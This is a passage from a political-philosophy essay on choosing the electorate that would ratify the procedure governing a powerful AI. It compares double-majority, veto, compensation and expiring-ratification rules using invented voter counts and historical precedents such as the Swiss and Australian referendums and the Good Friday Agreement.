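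Members also have to consider whom the newcomers would admit. In another example from Barberà and colleagues, a founder likes five candidates, each of whom likes one further person whom the founder dislikes. If he admits only his five friends at once, they admit the other five at the next opportunity. He does better to admit an enemy along with his friends. With that enemy already inside, the second five would have less reason not to admit someone his friends dislike, so his friends wait until the last round to admit the second five. Voters in the developer countries who would gladly include Ghanaians might hesitate for a similar reason if they expected Ghanaians to add proxies for future people.

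### Asking idealized voters

An AI might work out which electorate people would choose if they knew more and had thought for longer, much as Arbital would let the idealized wishes of the living decide whether to admit the dead. But the AI has to start from somebody's wishes, and whose it starts from can change the result. Suppose that on reflection 13 of the 20 people in the developer countries would let only the living vote, and 7 would add the proxies. Of the other 80 people, 30 would let only the living vote and 50 would add the proxies. The AI would report that only the living should vote, by 13 to 7, if it started from the developer countries, but that proxies should vote too, by 57 to 43, if it started from everyone alive.

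The AI also needs a method of idealizing people, which the ratifying vote is supposed to choose. The organizers could apply all three procedures to all three groups and compare the nine forecasts. If all nine gave the same electorate, the starting point would matter much less, and supporters of each procedure would have their own reason to accept the answer. If they differed, the organizers would have to choose between them. People would also need to trust the forecasts, which would probably come from the developers' own systems.

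Even nine matching forecasts would not amount to consent. Abizadeh distinguishes liberalism, which requires that a law be justifiable to everyone, from democracy, which requires that people actually take part in justifying it. An enlightened autocrat's laws could meet the liberal requirement without being democratic. An AI that correctly predicted Kezia's approval without anyone asking her would be in much the same position.

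### A majority in every electorate

Arrhenius separates an ideal from the methods people use to approximate it. A utilitarian can believe that the right act maximizes welfare and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating. The organizers could likewise keep disagreeing about the ideal electorate while they look for a rule that works tolerably well whoever is right.

One such rule lets several electorates vote and ratifies a procedure only if it wins in all of them. Switzerland and Australia do something like this when they change their constitutions. A Swiss amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons. In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters supported a proposal to make Swiss companies liable for harm they did abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. An Australian amendment needs a national majority and a majority in at least four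 of the six states. In 1977, 62 per cent of voters supported holding elections for both houses of parliament at the same time, but the proposal failed because only three states had a majority in favour.

In both countries people mostly accept the list of cantons or states. The votes on the Good Friday Agreement in 1998 are a closer precedent, because the boundary was part of the dispute. The agreement won 71 per cent of the vote in Northern Ireland and 94 per cent in the Republic, so its supporters could claim a mandate without settling which electorate was right. Arrhenius cites an estimate that 96 per cent of Catholics supported it but only 52 per cent of Protestants. If the agreement had also needed a majority of Protestants, a drop of two or three points in their support would have defeated it.

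In the invented example, the rule ratifies no procedure, because each one wins in exactly one of the three electorates. Removing one would not help, because no two procedures finish in the same order in all three.

A yes-or-no vote on light correction alone might succeed, since nobody in the example ranks it last. If a failed vote means that no one builds the AI, and everyone prefers their second choice to that outcome, light correction passes unanimously in all three electorates. But suppose a failed vote leaves the developers free to choose, and everyone expects them to choose full extrapolation. The 12 people in the developer countries who like full extrapolation best will then vote no. Light correction loses there by 12 to 8, and the developers go ahead with full extrapolation.

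Deadlock therefore favours whoever already controls the systems. If the United States and China made up the developer electorate, just over a tenth of humanity could block a procedure that everyone else supported. The organizers could try to bar the developers from proceeding after a failed vote, but some government would have to enforce the ban. Such a ban would also give people who wanted no such AI at all a reason to cause a deadlock.

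The list of electorates is also a choice of boundary. In the example, someone in a developer country votes in all three electorates, someone elsewhere votes in two, and a proxy votes in one. A different list, with separate electorates for Africa, Asia and Europe, would let different people block a procedure. Under this rule, an organizer can get a procedure passed by leaving an electorate out, but never by adding one. For example, full extrapolation passes if the developer countries are the only electorate. This is a reason to prefer long lists, although each added electorate makes deadlock more likely.

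### A veto for each electorate

Each electorate could instead eliminate the option that most of its voters rank last. All 20 people in the developer countries rank community reflection last, and so do 55 of the 100 living people, so both electorates eliminate it. Once the proxies join, 195 of the 250 voters rank full extrapolation last, so that electorate eliminates full extrapolation. All three electorates keep light correction, although it is the first choice of only 23 of the 250 voters.

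Light correction's success depends partly on which electorates the organizers list. If they leave out the electorate with proxies, the other two both strike out community reflection but disagree about whether full extrapolation or light correction is better. If the organizers instead add a fourth electorate of people who contributed to the project, and most contributors rank light correction last, no option is left.

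Voters could also deliberately get every option struck out. Suppose people fill in a separate ballot for each electorate they belong to. On the developer-country ballot, the 12 supporters of full extrapolation could insincerely rank light correction last. That electorate would then strike out light correction, and the other two would strike out community reflection and full extrapolation as before. If a failed vote left the developers free to choose, the 12 might get full extrapolation after all.

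To make sure one option survives, the organizers could have the three electorates take turns striking out options until one is left. If each electorate strikes out the remaining option that most of its voters like least, light correction survives in five of the six possible orders. The exception is when everyone alive goes first and the developer countries go second. The living strike out community reflection, and the developer countries then strike out light correction by 12 to 8, which leaves full extrapolation. The living could prevent this by striking out full extrapolation first. But if the developer countries went first and the living second, the developer countries could plan ahead too. They would strike out light correction, and the living would then keep full extrapolation over community reflection by 55 to 45.

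### Protecting people who have no vote

The choice of electorate matters less if the voters have less power over everyone else. Saunders would forbid a group from harming outsiders, and the organizers could write something more specific into every procedure on offer, such as a rule that the AI must leave people free to travel. Kezia would then lose less by having no vote. Australia's constitution has a narrow protection of this sort. An amendment can't reduce a state's share of the seats in parliament unless most voters in that state approve.

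Judges usually interpret such protections. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks it undemocratic for unelected judges to have the last word on laws, while Ronald Dworkin thought it could be democratic if their rulings promoted the equality that justifies democracy. *Who Should Decide?* recommends asking instead whether courts protect the values at stake better than the feasible alternatives would. By that standard, a court that protects people from an electorate they don't belong to is easier to defend than one that overrules its own voters, because the outsiders can't vote anyone out of office. But if the developer countries set up the court, they could probably limit its powers.

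The organizers could also require the voters to compensate outsiders. Suppose 20 voters would each gain 3 units from full extrapolation compared with light correction, and 80 outsiders would each lose half a unit. The voters would gain 60 units and the outsiders would lose 40, so the voters could compensate them fully and still gain 20. If each outsider lost a full unit, the voters would owe 80 units, more than their gain, and would do better to choose light correction. Requiring full compensation can therefore lead selfish voters to make the choice they would make if they gave everyone's losses equal weight.

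This assumes that someone can measure the losses and that the voters can compensate for them. Money may replace a fisherman's income, but it isn't obvious what payment would make up for Kezia being unable to leave her village. The organizers would also have to decide what to compare the result with. If they compared it with having no AI, a new medicine might leave nearly everyone better off, and then Kezia would get nothing. If they compared it with the result of the procedure each person would have liked best, almost everyone could claim something. Noor could claim nothing under either comparison if she would not have existed under another procedure.

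Voters could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance to give everyone outside the electorate a fixed share of the income from the AI. Nobody would have to prove an injury to receive it. The payment would probably be too large for some people and far too small for others, and voters might come to think that making it entitles them to ignore the people who receive it.

### A ratification that expires

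In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. He had worked out from mortality tables that most of the adults who adopted it would be dead by then, and he thought the dead had no right to bind the living. Madison replied that as the date approached, property rights would become uncertain and people would be encouraged to struggle over what came next.

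If a ratification lapsed after 20 years, a mistake about the electorate might do less lasting damage. Mina, who is six at the first vote, could take part in the second at 26. Chloe, born in year 5, would be 15 at the second vote and have to wait for the third, unless the voting age were lowered. Roughly a third of the adults at the second vote would have been children at the first or not yet born.

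Much depends on what happens if the second vote produces no winner. If the AI would shut down, and hospitals depend on it, people may renew a procedure they dislike just to keep the hospitals running. If the old procedure stays in force until voters agree on a new one, it hasn't really expired, and its supporters can keep it by preventing agreement. As a compromise, the AI might maintain essential services but take on nothing new until a vote succeeds.

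New York State has a gentler arrangement. Every 20 years, its voters decide whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. If they say no, as they did by about five to one in 2017, the existing constitution stays in force. For the ratifying vote, a regular question of this kind would avoid a sudden shutdown, but the procedure would still have the advantage of already being in place, and many of the voters would have grown up under it. Under either arrangement, voting again achieves nothing if people can no longer change what the AI does.

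The organizers would have to decide in advance who votes the second time, because the first voters may want to keep the electorate as it is. They could let the developer countries vote in year 0, on condition that everyone alive votes in year 20. But 12 of the 20 people in the developer countries would expect to lose full extrapolation in the second vote. Those 12 would have 20 years to repeal the condition, while their countries controlled the AI.
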